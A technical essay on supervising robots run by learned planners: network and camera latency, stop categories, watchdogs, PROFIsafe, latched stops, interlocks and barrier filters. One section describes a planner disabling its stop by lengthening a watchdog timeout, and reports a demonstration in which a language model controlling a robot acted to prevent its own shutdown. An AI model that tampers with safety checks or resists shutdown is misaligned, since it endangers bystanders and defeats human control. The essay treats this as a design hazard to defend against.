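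Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, reach a similar conclusion about people who steer robots directly. They put typical delays at more than 300 milliseconds on 3G mobile networks, 50 to 150 on 4G and 10 to 50 on 5G. They argue that 5G already meets the needs of most applications under good conditions, and that further network improvements bring diminishing returns because the operator has become the limiting factor. Their own experiment, which is only an illustration, had five people guide a loop along a wire with a surgical robot. Performance varied strongly with experience even though the round trip took less than 20 milliseconds. The argument is stronger for a supervisor who is only watching, because noticing a problem takes longer than correcting a movement already under way.

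A faster network can make direct control practical where an operator would otherwise have to move and wait. More bandwidth can also give the supervisor a clearer picture, which might help them notice a hazard sooner. A faster network may also reduce the occasional very long delays that averages hide, which Varga and Haidegger list as a remaining bottleneck for remote driving. But in the warehouse, cutting the delay from 150 milliseconds each way to 10 would save only 28 centimetres of travel.

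### Delays in real systems

The warehouse robot's delay of 150 milliseconds is realistic for a good connection, but real systems vary widely, and published figures often cover different parts of the delay.

| System | What the figure covers | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory robot, wired local network | Network round trip | 6.6 ms |
| Same robot, Wi-Fi | Network round trip | 58.4 ms |
| Same robot, 4G mobile network | Network round trip | 115.4 ms |
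| Same robot, Finland to the United States | Network round trip | 240.7 ms |
| May Mobility | One way | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Waymo | One way | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas |
| Nuro | One way | 200 ms |
| Motional | One way | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Zoox | One way | Worst case 333 ms |
| Agricultural robot | Camera to robot movement | 1,507 ms on average |

The laboratory figures come from *A Novel Latency Composition Analysis for Telerobotic Performance Insights* (2024). They exclude camera delay, and the webcam in that experiment alone took 100 milliseconds, longer than the whole Wi-Fi round trip. The paper also cites a series of remote operations over 5G in which control signals took about 18 milliseconds and video took about 350 milliseconds. Video contains far more data than commands do, so a supervisor's view can be badly out of date even when the link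 delivers a stop command almost at once.

*Latency characterization in real-time robot supervision via network camera system* (Nguyen and Chosa, 2026) describes an extreme case of camera delay in a cheap system for supervising robots such as mowers. A computer watches the robot through a fixed camera and sends a command if the robot leaves a permitted area. To measure the camera's delay, Nguyen and Chosa pointed the camera at a digital clock and used a high-speed camera to film the clock and the computer screen together. Capturing an image and getting it onto the screen took 1,335 milliseconds on average, or 88.6% of the total delay. Processing the image took only about 14 milliseconds, and the robot's tracks took another 157 milliseconds to move after a command.

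At 0.2 m/s, the mower travels about 0.30 metres during the average total delay. Nguyen and Chosa consider that acceptable for mowing, but not for work that needs centimetre accuracy, and they recommend a safety margin equal to that distance. That margin seems too small, because at least one image in their measurements took more than 9.9 seconds to arrive, and the mower would travel about two metres in that time. They also recommend slowing down near boundaries and fitting proximity sensors for emergency stops, which would still work when the image is ten seconds old. If the warehouse supervisor had this camera, the robot would travel 3.3 metres before a remote stop, so replacing the camera would achieve more than training the supervisor.

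The robotaxi figures come from the companies' answers to the Senate inquiry. Aurora and Tesla gave none, and the report doesn't separate the delays from the camera, network and display. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares the figures with research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. Cardinaels and colleagues review evidence that about 300 milliseconds is enough to create a mismatch between what operators expect and what the robot does, which increases errors and mental load. One study of remote surgery put the upper limit for safe operation at 320 milliseconds, while another put the acceptable limit at 100.

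The comparison with robotaxis is loose. A person who is steering is affected by the delay in both directions, so 250 milliseconds each way adds up to half a second. But most robotaxi staff only answer questions, and the Senate report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. An answer that was right for the picture they saw may be wrong by the time it reaches the car. Zoox told the inquiry that its cars would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if the guidance conflicted with reality or was unsafe. As with Waymo's cars, this works only for conflicts that the sensors can detect.

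### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a queuing car and quickly crossed the road between it and a large vehicle ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

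A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Both actions were useful, but neither could have prevented the collision.

Waymo doesn't assign its agents to watch for hazards and brake. If it did, the car, moving at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), would have gone nearly 14 metres before a stop command arrived, assuming Waymo's domestic latency of 150 milliseconds each way and the 1.5-second reaction time from the warehouse. With no network delay, it would still have gone more than 11 metres. The NTSB account doesn't include how long the girl was visible, and the investigators haven't determined the cause, so nobody can yet compare the car's response with that of a good driver on board. But a person in Michigan is very unlikely to be quick enough to stop the car for a child who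 runs out from between parked or queuing cars.

### While the model is still computing

A learned planner may detect a hazard before a person does, but it also needs time to compute a response. The travel equation still applies, with the model's computing time in place of the person's reaction time. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts the typical computing time of large VLAs at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites 321 milliseconds for a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on a data-centre processor. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds for a different model on a consumer graphics card.

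Suppose the warehouse robot's planner runs in a data centre 150 milliseconds away, takes 321 milliseconds to compute, and recognises an obstacle in the first image that shows it. The robot then stops in 0.97 metres. With an 80-millisecond model on the robot itself, this falls to 0.43 metres. Both distances are far shorter than a remote supervisor can achieve, provided that the model recognises the obstacle and commands a stop. If the obstacle appears just after the camera has taken an image, the robot also has to wait for the next computation, which could add a third of a metre or more in the data-centre case.

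Most recent VLAs produce a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, to avoid computing every small movement separately. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out the actions, stops, and waits for the next chunk. *SmolVLA* (2025), which describes a robot that sends its observations to a model on a server, calls these pauses "blind lags". The model processes no new images while the robot carries out a chunk.

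Newer systems compute the next chunk while the robot is carrying out the current one. The robot no longer pauses, but its new actions are based on an image from before the computation began. If the controller acts every 20 milliseconds, a 321-millisecond computation takes up 16 controller steps. The delay also includes network communication, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), so a planner in a data centre falls further behind than its computing time alone suggests.

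The new chunk may also conflict with the old one. In an example from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. Switching halfway could make the arm jerk or follow a path that is in neither chunk. Real-time chunking addresses this by fixing the actions the robot will carry out while the new chunk is being computed and having the model fill in the rest to fit them. A variant trains the model with simulated delays so that it learns to continue from actions already under way.

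*VLASH* (2025) gives the model something like a predictive display. It adds the pending movements to the robot's current position to predict where the robot will be when the new actions start, and gives the model that position. This corrects for the robot's own motion, but the image still shows the surroundings as they were, so a person who has moved since it was taken appears in the wrong place. *RAVEL* (2026) goes further by revising the pending actions as new observations arrive.

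Commands can also expire. In *DynamicVLA* (2026), a system for handling moving objects, each action is meant for a particular moment. When a chunk of actions arrives, the robot skips those whose time has passed and begins with the first one that is still valid. Where two chunks overlap, the newer prediction replaces the older. If a network fault delays a chunk until all its actions have expired, the robot has nothing valid to carry out, and someone must have decided in advance what it does in that case.

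Another option is to split the model between the cloud and the robot. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) puts a large model in the cloud and a small controller on the robot, and trains them together so that the controller can combine old output from the cloud with its own current image. Task success remained high with delays of up to 40 steps, twice the longest in training, but the only evidence from a real robot is a small pilot. Task success also doesn't measure stopping distance, so a robot might finish nearly every task under delay and still react too late when somebody reaches into its path.

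When a robot pauses to compute, its supervisor has a moment to look at it and object, much like the wait in move-and-wait. These methods remove that pause by keeping the robot moving smoothly while it computes, and the supervisor can't tell from its movement how old its information is. A display could at least show the age of the image the current action is based on.

It would also make sense for the supervisor's approvals to expire. By the time an approval reaches the warehouse robot, the scene it refers to is 1.8 seconds old, so it should lapse if it arrives too late or if the robot has moved in the meantime. A stop command should never expire, because stopping late is better than not stopping. It also needs to go straight to the local controller and cancel the pending actions. If it goes to the planner as a new instruction, the robot may continue the old chunk until the model has finished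 processing the command.

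## Emergency stops and the loss of the connection

A stop command sent straight to the local controller can still fail if the machine does something dangerous when it obeys, or if the connection breaks before the command arrives. Factory engineers had good solutions to both problems long before language models were connected to robots. Most of these solutions work no matter who or what commands the machine, but some assume that a person is sending the commands or that a machine without power is harmless.

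### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, describes them roughly as follows:

- Category 0: cut the power immediately.
- Category 1: bring the machine to a controlled standstill, then cut the power.
- Category 2: bring the machine to a controlled standstill and leave the power on.

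A category 0 stop needs the fewest working parts, because no software has to slow the machine down. But the machine may coast, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a product manual, warns people to stay out of the area until it has stopped. A category 1 stop is usually smoother because the motors help with the braking, but it needs a working controller. In the equipment the manual describes, the controlled braking isn't a safety function, so the dependable part of the stop is the power cut at the end.

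Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* bases the choice of category on a risk assessment of the particular machine. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, is stricter about category 2, ruling it out for stops in the event of danger and reserving it for changes of operating mode. This restriction makes sense for a machine controlled by a learned planner, because the motors still have power after a category 2 stop and the planner's next command could set them moving again unless something else blocks it.

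### Making silence mean stop

Engineers can make a wired stop button fail safely by letting the machine run only while current flows through the button. Pressing the button or cutting the wire interrupts the current and stops the machine. A network link doesn't have this property. If a warehouse robot receives nothing from its supervisor for a second, the supervisor may see no need to intervene, or the link may have failed.

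*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes steering two robotic rubbish bins around public squares in New York. During early tests, a robot could go out of range just before a stop command arrived, and its motor controller would keep following the last command it had received. The operators could do nothing in software to stop it, because no message was getting through.

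The solution was a watchdog on the motor controller board, which shut down the motors if it received no command for one second. The operators' system sent commands continuously, even if the command was zero speed. The operators also had to hold down a button to make the robot move.

This watchdog works because the commands come from a person's controls. If a learned planner sends them instead, they keep arriving and resetting the timer, even if the supervisor's connection failed ten minutes ago. A robot with a remote planner and a remote supervisor therefore needs two watchdogs, one for each link. The sign-of-life messages that reset the supervisor's watchdog have to come from the supervisor's own station. If only the supervisor's link fails, the robot should stop when the supervisor's job is to watch and veto. When the supervisor only answers questions, the robot can reasonably finish its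 task and wait at the next point where it needs an answer.

PROFIsafe, a factory protocol, shows how to send safety messages properly over an untrusted network. Before its first release in 1999, safety circuits needed their own wires and relays because standards prohibited using ordinary networks. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains the "black channel" principle behind the protocol. The designers assume nothing about the network's reliability, and the devices at the two ends do all the checking. The same protocol can then run over copper, optical fibre or radio, and nobody has to assess the safety of every transmission path.

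The network may lose, repeat, delay, reorder, misdirect or corrupt a message. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution*, four measures deal with these errors:

- Both ends count the messages, so the receiver can tell if one is missing, repeated or out of order.
- A watchdog at the receiver restarts only when a message with a new number arrives. An old message that a network switch had stored and sent again wouldn't restart it.
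- Each pair of devices has a unique code, which exposes a message meant for another machine.
- A checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, reveals corrupted data.

Each end keeps a message counter and includes the count when it calculates the checksum, but the count isn't sent in the message. If the counters disagree, the checksums do too. When the receiver detects an error, it replaces the incoming values with zeros, which normally cut the power.

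SIL 3, the strictest level that PROFIsafe supports, allows a whole safety function about one dangerous failure in ten million hours. PROFIsafe may use only 1% of that allowance, or one failure in a billion hours. This limit applies to bad messages that the receiver accepts as good. It does not cover lost messages, because a lost message eventually stops the machine, which counts as safe. An unreliable network therefore causes needless stops. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International permits radio links only if they are secure and reliable enough to avoid these "nuisance trips".

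A checksum detects accidental errors in a message, but an attacker can calculate a valid checksum for a false message. A secret key solves that problem, as described in the later sections on authentication.

### How long the watchdog should wait

A longer watchdog timeout reduces false stops but lets the robot travel farther after it loses the connection. Suppose the supervisor's station sends a message every 50 milliseconds and a warehouse robot stops after 300 milliseconds without one. Six losses in a row then trigger a stop. If the network loses 10% of messages at random, the chance of losing any given six consecutive messages is one in a million. The station sends 72,000 messages an hour, so the robot makes about 0.07 false stops an hour, or roughly one every two eight-hour shifts.

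Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when the robot drives behind a metal shelf. Suppose the average loss is still 10%, but after each lost message the next one has a 50% chance of being lost too. The same watchdog would then trigger about 112 times an hour, if somebody restarted the robot immediately each time.

| Watchdog | Losses in a row | False stops per hour, random loss | False stops per hour, bursts | Travel from last message to standstill |
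| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 ms | 3 | 65 | 900 | 0.50 m |
| 300 ms | 6 | 0.07 | 112 | 0.65 m |
| 500 ms | 10 | Almost none | 7 | 0.85 m |
| 1,000 ms | 20 | Almost none | 0.007 | 1.35 m |

The travel figures assume full speed until the watchdog triggers, then the same 0.10 seconds of controller time and 0.25 metres of braking as before. If losses are random, waiting 500 milliseconds instead of 300 practically eliminates false stops and adds 20 centimetres of travel. If losses come in bursts, the robot has to wait a full second to reduce false stops to one in about six days, and it travels 70 centimetres further than with the 300-millisecond setting. Sending messages more often helps less than one might expect, because a 400-millisecond outage blocks every message due during it.

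A better compromise might be to slow the robot to a very low speed after three missed messages and stop it only after ten or twenty. If messages were lost at random, the robot would slow down about once a minute, which is annoying, but nobody would have to restart it.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio emergency stop for the rescue robot of the same name. The materials for the sender and receiver cost about 83 euros. The handheld sender broadcasts its state 20 times a second (every 50 milliseconds) over two short-range radio links, and about nine times a second over a third link with a longer range. The motors lose power if all three links are silent for 300 milliseconds, so interference on one link does not stop the robot.

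Fabian and colleagues switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five situations. The signal took 8 milliseconds on average with a clear line of sight, behind a pillar or through a glass door. Through a stone wall, it took 33 milliseconds on average and 128 at worst. With only the long-range link working, it took 249 milliseconds on average and 268 at worst. They timed how long the power took to come back on after they released the stop, because leftover voltage and the 300-millisecond timeout would have distorted the timing of the power going off. They didn't time how long the robot took to come to rest, so the figures cover only the signal and the switch.

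The long-range link is a weak backup. At nine messages a second, losing two in a row leaves a gap of about 330 milliseconds, which is long enough to stop the robot.

Factory equipment often works with much shorter times. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (Melnyk, Tesfay and colleagues, 2018) describes portable control panels that send a sign-of-life message every 4 to 8 milliseconds, with watchdog timeouts typically below 30 milliseconds. The paper reports simulations of two such safety devices sharing a Wi-Fi channel with 5 to 50 augmented-reality devices that sent large amounts of data. With ordinary Wi-Fi, in which devices compete for airtime, the longest delay always exceeded the 8-millisecond deadline. When the access point polled the devices on a schedule that favoured urgent traffic, the safety messages always met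 the deadline. A remote supervisor's video could delay stop messages in the same way, so the stop needs reserved airtime or a separate link.

Moving between radio cells also causes long gaps. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, measured how long a portable stop switch takes to move from one base station to another. They simulated the movement by weakening the signal in cables, and recorded 300 handovers at each signal strength. With a weak signal, 99% took less than 0.95 seconds, but weakening it by another 3 decibels nearly doubled the average time. At moderate strength, a few still took as long as 2.6 seconds. Even connecting to a single station took at least 0.45 seconds, so a robot with a 300-millisecond watchdog would stop at every handover. Beuster and colleagues suggest adding a second radio, so that the switch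 can join the new cell before it leaves the old one, or handing over only at a safe moment.

### A robot that falls when the power goes

Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot but makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried a small cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the cell's open side. If someone broke one of its beams or pressed the stop button, a safety controller sent a PROFIsafe message by radio. Software on the robot then commanded the walking controller to bring it to a balanced standstill.

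| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Message crosses the radio link | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms if the watchdog has to trigger |
| Robot's computer receives the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which is the sum of the slowest times if the radio link works. If the link fails and the robot has to wait for the watchdog, the sum is about 1.27 seconds. In either case the robot's own movement takes up most of the time, so a faster network would barely help.

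The total determines how far the light curtain has to be from the robot. The standard ISO 13855 assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so they would cover 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.27. Both distances are longer than the cell's shorter side, which is 1.5 metres. Designers also have to add an allowance for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them, and a further allowance if the robot can walk towards the curtain.

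A legged robot can't freeze the moment it receives a stop command. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down first, and braking too hard may topple it. Once standing still, it needs working sensors, software and motors to stay upright, whereas a parked warehouse robot stays upright without them.

Ding and colleagues cut the connection to a humanoid robot in 12 trials, using four methods that included switching off the radio access point and stopping the safety controller. The robot reached a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are very few for a safety function. A robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still stay upright in all 12 trials about one time in twenty. In an ordinary Siemens design that cuts the power with two monitored switches, the switches have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. No such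 estimate exists for the humanoid's balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. The team has not yet reported how stopping distance changes with speed, or how often the system stops for no reason.

They tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1. While the robot stands under power, however, the stop looks more like category 2, which wenglor's rule excludes when there is danger. The robot could instead kneel or sit down before cutting its power, which would fit category 1 better but take longer.

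A learned planner complicates this further because the balancing software has to keep running when the planner stops. That is fairly simple if the planner only chooses tasks and a separate controller moves the legs. If a single VLA controls the whole body, blocking its output also stops balance control, so the robot needs another controller that can take over in the middle of a step.

### Vehicles and other machines that can't just stop

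A self-driving car shouldn't stop in its lane whenever it loses the mobile network. It may have to drive some distance to reach its minimal risk condition, which is typically a stop out of traffic, and it needs working sensors, steering and route planning to get there. "Minimal risk" is relative to the options the vehicle has, so if the steering has failed, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do.

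The severity of a lost connection depends on whether the vehicle is driven from on board or remotely. Robotaxis carry their driving systems on board, so they lose only the advice of their remote staff. As described earlier, Aurora's and Waymo's vehicles can pull over without that advice. A vehicle under direct remote control, or one whose planner runs in a data centre, stops receiving the instructions it needs to drive.

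At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car travels 1.3 metres before a 300-millisecond watchdog timer expires, and stopping where it is is probably acceptable. At 65 mph it travels almost nine metres before it starts to brake, and then stops where the drivers behind don't expect it. The remote planner could send a fallback path with every command, such as a route to the shoulder, for the vehicle to follow if the messages stop. But that path would be as old as the last message, so the vehicle would still need its own sensors to brake for anything that had since moved into the way.

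Other machines can also be dangerous when stopped. A hovering drone falls if it loses power. A gripper that needs power to hold on drops its load, and an arm that has trapped someone's hand may keep it trapped if the brakes lock. Athena can climb stairs at 45 degrees, where cutting motor power is riskier than on a flat floor.

A machine may therefore need a different safe state for each stage of its work. PROFIsafe partly supports this with a message flag that can switch a device to a safe state other than loss of power, such as low speed. But somebody has to decide beforehand which state suits which situation, and a general-purpose planner can get a robot into situations nobody anticipated, such as standing halfway up a stepladder with a pan of hot oil.

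It may be easier to keep the planner from putting the machine in a situation where it can't stop safely. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still reach a balanced stop and intervenes before that becomes impossible. The monitor gives a probability rather than a guarantee, so it could reduce falls but wouldn't satisfy a safety certifier.

### Staying stopped

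A latched stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, even if its cause is gone. In the Siemens cell, the operator has to clear the light curtain or release the stop button, and then confirm on a control panel that work can resume. PROFIsafe normally requires an operator's confirmation after a communication error too.

Without a latch, a robot on a poor connection would stop and start unpredictably, and someone who had walked up to see what was wrong could be standing in front of it when the signal returned. A learned planner makes the latch more important because it keeps sending commands. If the robot could move as soon as a message got through, the planner's next command would restart it, possibly following a plan made before the stop.

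Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, give a compact rule for a latched stop. They built a humanoid assistant for simulated surgery in which a language model chooses the tasks and a VLA carries out the handovers. Their rule is

ℓₜ = eₜ ∨ (ℓₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬rₜ)

where ℓₜ is 1 if the stop is in force at time t, eₜ is 1 if a detector reports a fault at that moment, and rₜ is 1 if a reset signal arrives from outside. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The stop is in force if there is a fault now, or if it was in force a moment ago and no reset has arrived. A fault that disappears doesn't release the robot, and a reset has no effect while the fault is still there.

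The rule works only if the reset signal rₜ is protected, because a planner that can send rₜ itself can clear the latch. Permission to stop a machine is separate from permission to restart it, as a later section explains.

In the system that Sangchai and colleagues tested, the spoken word "STOP" halts the robot arm, and the arm stays still until the user says "OKAY". People often say "okay" to acknowledge that something has gone wrong, so a bystander could restart the arm by accident. A reset should require an action that nobody performs by chance. The reset should also permit movement without starting it, so that the planner can make a new plan first.

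### Keeping the stop out of the planner's reach

A stop is most dependable when it doesn't pass through any software that the planner runs on or can change, partly because it can then act faster. The humanoid in *RoboAssist* has a vision-language model that watches for people who come too close, and a separate monitor that checks forces and joint movements against fixed thresholds. The force monitor responded in 20 milliseconds on average, and the vision-language model in 4.8 seconds. The two respond to different hazards, so their times aren't directly comparable, but a robot moving at the warehouse robot's speed would travel nearly five metres in 4.8 seconds. In tests where the cameras couldn't see the hazard, the humanoid responded correctly 40% of the time without the separate monitor and every time with it. Jia and colleagues ran only five trials in this condition, so the percentages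 are rough.

The spoken "STOP" command bypasses the language model, so the arm doesn't have to wait for the model's output. But the command still depends on speech recognition, which probably accounts for much of the 1.41 seconds the arm took to stop. Sangchai and colleagues report that the system detected the word reliably, although each of the three participants said it only once in the recognition test. They don't describe any sign-of-life message from the microphone. If the microphone's cable came loose, the arm would presumably keep moving, and the user wouldn't discover the fault until they tried to stop it. A spoken command is a useful extra, but it shouldn't be the only way to stop the arm.

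A failure in the planner can also disable the stop if both run on the same computer. If the planner uses up all the memory or crashes the operating system, the program that receives the stop command may crash too. A watchdog on a separate processor would detect that the computer had stopped sending signals and cut the power.

The other main reason is that planners increasingly write code and change settings, so a planner could disable a stop without any hostile purpose. Suppose a warehouse manager asks it to find out why the robot keeps halting in aisle 6. The planner could end the halts by raising the watchdog timeout from 300 milliseconds to ten seconds, but the robot would then drive ten metres after losing its connection. In a 2026 demonstration by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, a language model in control of a robot sometimes acted to prevent its own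 shutdown. How often a planner in ordinary use would interfere with a stop, whether to fix a problem or to avoid shutdown, is hard to estimate. Making interference impossible is much easier, at least on a machine that is safe without power.

Athena shows how little this can take. Its motors receive power only while the radio receiver holds one electrical line at a high voltage, so a dead receiver stops the robot. A second line runs through physical buttons on the arm and can switch off the motors even if the stop board's own processor has crashed. For a robot with a learned planner, the same separation has to cover everything that decides whether the stop works:

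- The watchdog and the power switch should be on a processor that the planner can't reprogram.
- The planner shouldn't be able to change the timeout or the fault thresholds. PROFIsafe protects its settings with a checksum, but a planner with access to the configuration tool could change the settings and get a valid checksum for them.
- The planner shouldn't be able to generate the supervisor's sign-of-life messages or the reset signal.

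An independent stop doesn't take the situation into account, so it may halt the machine at a bad moment, for example with a forklift close behind. This is a good reason to let the planner or the local controller try a gentler stop first, with the independent stop as a backup after a fixed time. The planner shouldn't be able to extend that time, since its decisions may be at fault.

The humanoid is the hard case because its stop has to rely partly on software. In the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop message runs on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, next to the balancing software. A planner with administrator rights on that computer could change both programs. Designers can put the planner on another computer and let it send only movement requests, which the balancing software can ignore during a stop. The balancing software would still be uncertified, but the planner couldn't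 rewrite it.

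## Interlocks between the planner and the motors

An interlock prevents or limits a motion from the start, whereas a stop acts once something has gone wrong. The classic example is the switch on the guard door of a factory robot's cell. Like a wired stop button, it breaks the circuit and cuts the power when the door opens, whether the arm is following a programmer's routine, an operator's joystick or a language model. A speed limit in the local controller works the same way. If the limit is 1.0 m/s and the planner requests 3 m/s, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s.

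Both protections are dependable because each relies on a single quantity that the machine can measure well. But a guard door works only if people and robots stay on opposite sides of it. Robots that fetch bins or assist surgeons work among people, so their designers have to replace the door with a measured distance. A humanoid also has hands, so it could open a guard door or press a reset button that a bolted-down arm could not reach.

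Jia and colleagues use such a distance for their surgical humanoid. They define a protected region around the surgeon's workplace, and the robot's walking speed falls to zero as it approaches the edge. The rule multiplies the whole speed command by a factor between 0 and 1, regardless of direction. By that formula, a robot that has ended up inside the region can't walk out, so somebody has to move it. That may be sensible beside an operating table, but it would be inconvenient in a warehouse aisle.

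### Cutting slowly enough for a person to react

A speed limit can also give the supervisor time. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that cuts tumours out of model kidneys. In a partial nephrectomy, the surgeon removes a kidney tumour and a thin layer of healthy tissue around it, called the margin. A cut that strays into the tumour may leave cancer cells behind, and the surgeon may not find out until the laboratory results arrive hours or days later.

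One arm carries a depth camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other holds the tumour with a vacuum cup. A neural network, trained on simulated operations for each patient, infers from the visible surface where the tumour lies underneath. A conventional program with 15 fixed states then plans each cut. The team avoided a model that outputs motion directly, because such models offer no guarantee about what they will do next. The study is therefore evidence about interlocks and learned perception more than about learned planners.

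The robot has four layers of interlocks:

- An assistant can switch off the link through which outside commands reach the arms, which then hold their position. The assistant can also unplug the cutting tool.
- The supervisor can shut down the motion program from the computer. The arms' own watchdogs then apply a controlled stop within 2 milliseconds for the cutting arm and 8 for the other.
- The controller limits speed to 2 mm/s while the robot is cutting or inside tissue, 5 mm/s near tissue and 60 mm/s in free space.
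- The supervisor sees every cutting plan on a screen and has to approve it before the cutting arm moves. After a rejection, the robot takes a new image and plans again. The team regards this as the main protection against an unintended cut.

Only the speed limit works without a person. The robot is meant to leave a 6 mm margin around the tumour, so a needle that left its path and headed straight for the tumour would reach it in 3 seconds at 2 mm/s, or in a tenth of a second at the free-space speed.

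With the warehouse supervisor's reaction time of 1.5 seconds and 150 milliseconds of latency each way, the needle would travel 3.6 mm before a remote supervisor's stop command arrived. In theory, that is soon enough where the margin is 6 mm, which the needle takes three seconds to cross. At its narrowest point, however, the margin averaged 2.17 mm, and the needle would cross it in 1.1 seconds, before the command arrived.

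The robot removed eight tumours from eight hydrogel kidneys in 77 cuts, without cutting into any of the tumours. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, usually because the network's picture of the kidney differed from what the supervisor could see. Eight of those requests came in a single operation. The vacuum cup lost its grip three times, and someone had to reattach it by hand. In a comparison group, a human surgeon removed all four tumours and took less than four minutes on average, compared with twelve for the robot.

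The team also tested, for comparison, a version that looked at the kidney only once, at the start, and assumed that the tumour would move rigidly with the vacuum cup. All four attempts failed. The supervisor halted one because the needle had come too close to the vacuum cup, and in the other three the robot cut into the tumour. The arm was no faster in these trials, and a supervisor was watching, but nobody stopped those three cuts in time. Healthy tissue hides the tumour during deep cuts, so a supervisor with three seconds to react may still not see that anything is wrong.

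### A simple controller behind a complex one

Unlike a speed limit, which stays the same whatever the robot is doing, the Simplex arrangement lets a complex controller use the machine's full abilities until the machine gets close to danger, when a simple controller takes over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them runs the machine. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *GURU* (2026), which applies the pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents, others have since used it in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

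The safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the robot's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design. In the warehouse, the learned planner finds shelves and bins, while the safe controller may only be able to brake. Engineers can verify a program that small, but not the planner.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to succeed. From full speed, the warehouse robot needs 0.35 metres to stop once something on board triggers the brakes. To keep the robot at least 0.5 metres from a stationary person, the monitor has to switch while the robot is at least 0.85 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so switching at 0.95 metres is safer.

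Simplex suits machines that can easily reach a safe state. For a humanoid, the safe controller has to be the balancing software, which nobody has yet certified, so Simplex only moves the hard problem to that software. The backup also needs to be a different kind of program from the main controller. *GURU* cites experience with digital instruments in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A second VLA trained on the same data would be a poor backup for the first.

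### Trimming a command with a barrier function

Simplex takes control away from the planner entirely. A control barrier function makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the machine within a limit. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. For a robot near a person, h can be the distance between them minus the minimum distance allowed. The filter then enforces

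ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α, chosen by the engineer, determines how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. Far from the boundary the robot may approach quickly, and at the boundary it may not approach at all.

Suppose a person stands 1.2 metres from the warehouse robot, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second. Then h is 0.7 metres. If the robot approaches at speed v, h shrinks at the same rate, so ḣ is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ 0.7 m/s. The planner requests 1.0 m/s, and the filter reduces it to 0.7 m/s.

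| Distance to the person | Room left (h) | Fastest approach allowed | Result of a 1.0 m/s request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner keeps requesting full speed, the robot slows down smoothly. It is 0.76 metres from the person after one second and 0.53 metres after three. In theory it never reaches 0.5 metres. The filter restricts only movement toward the person, so the planner can still drive the robot past the person or away from them.

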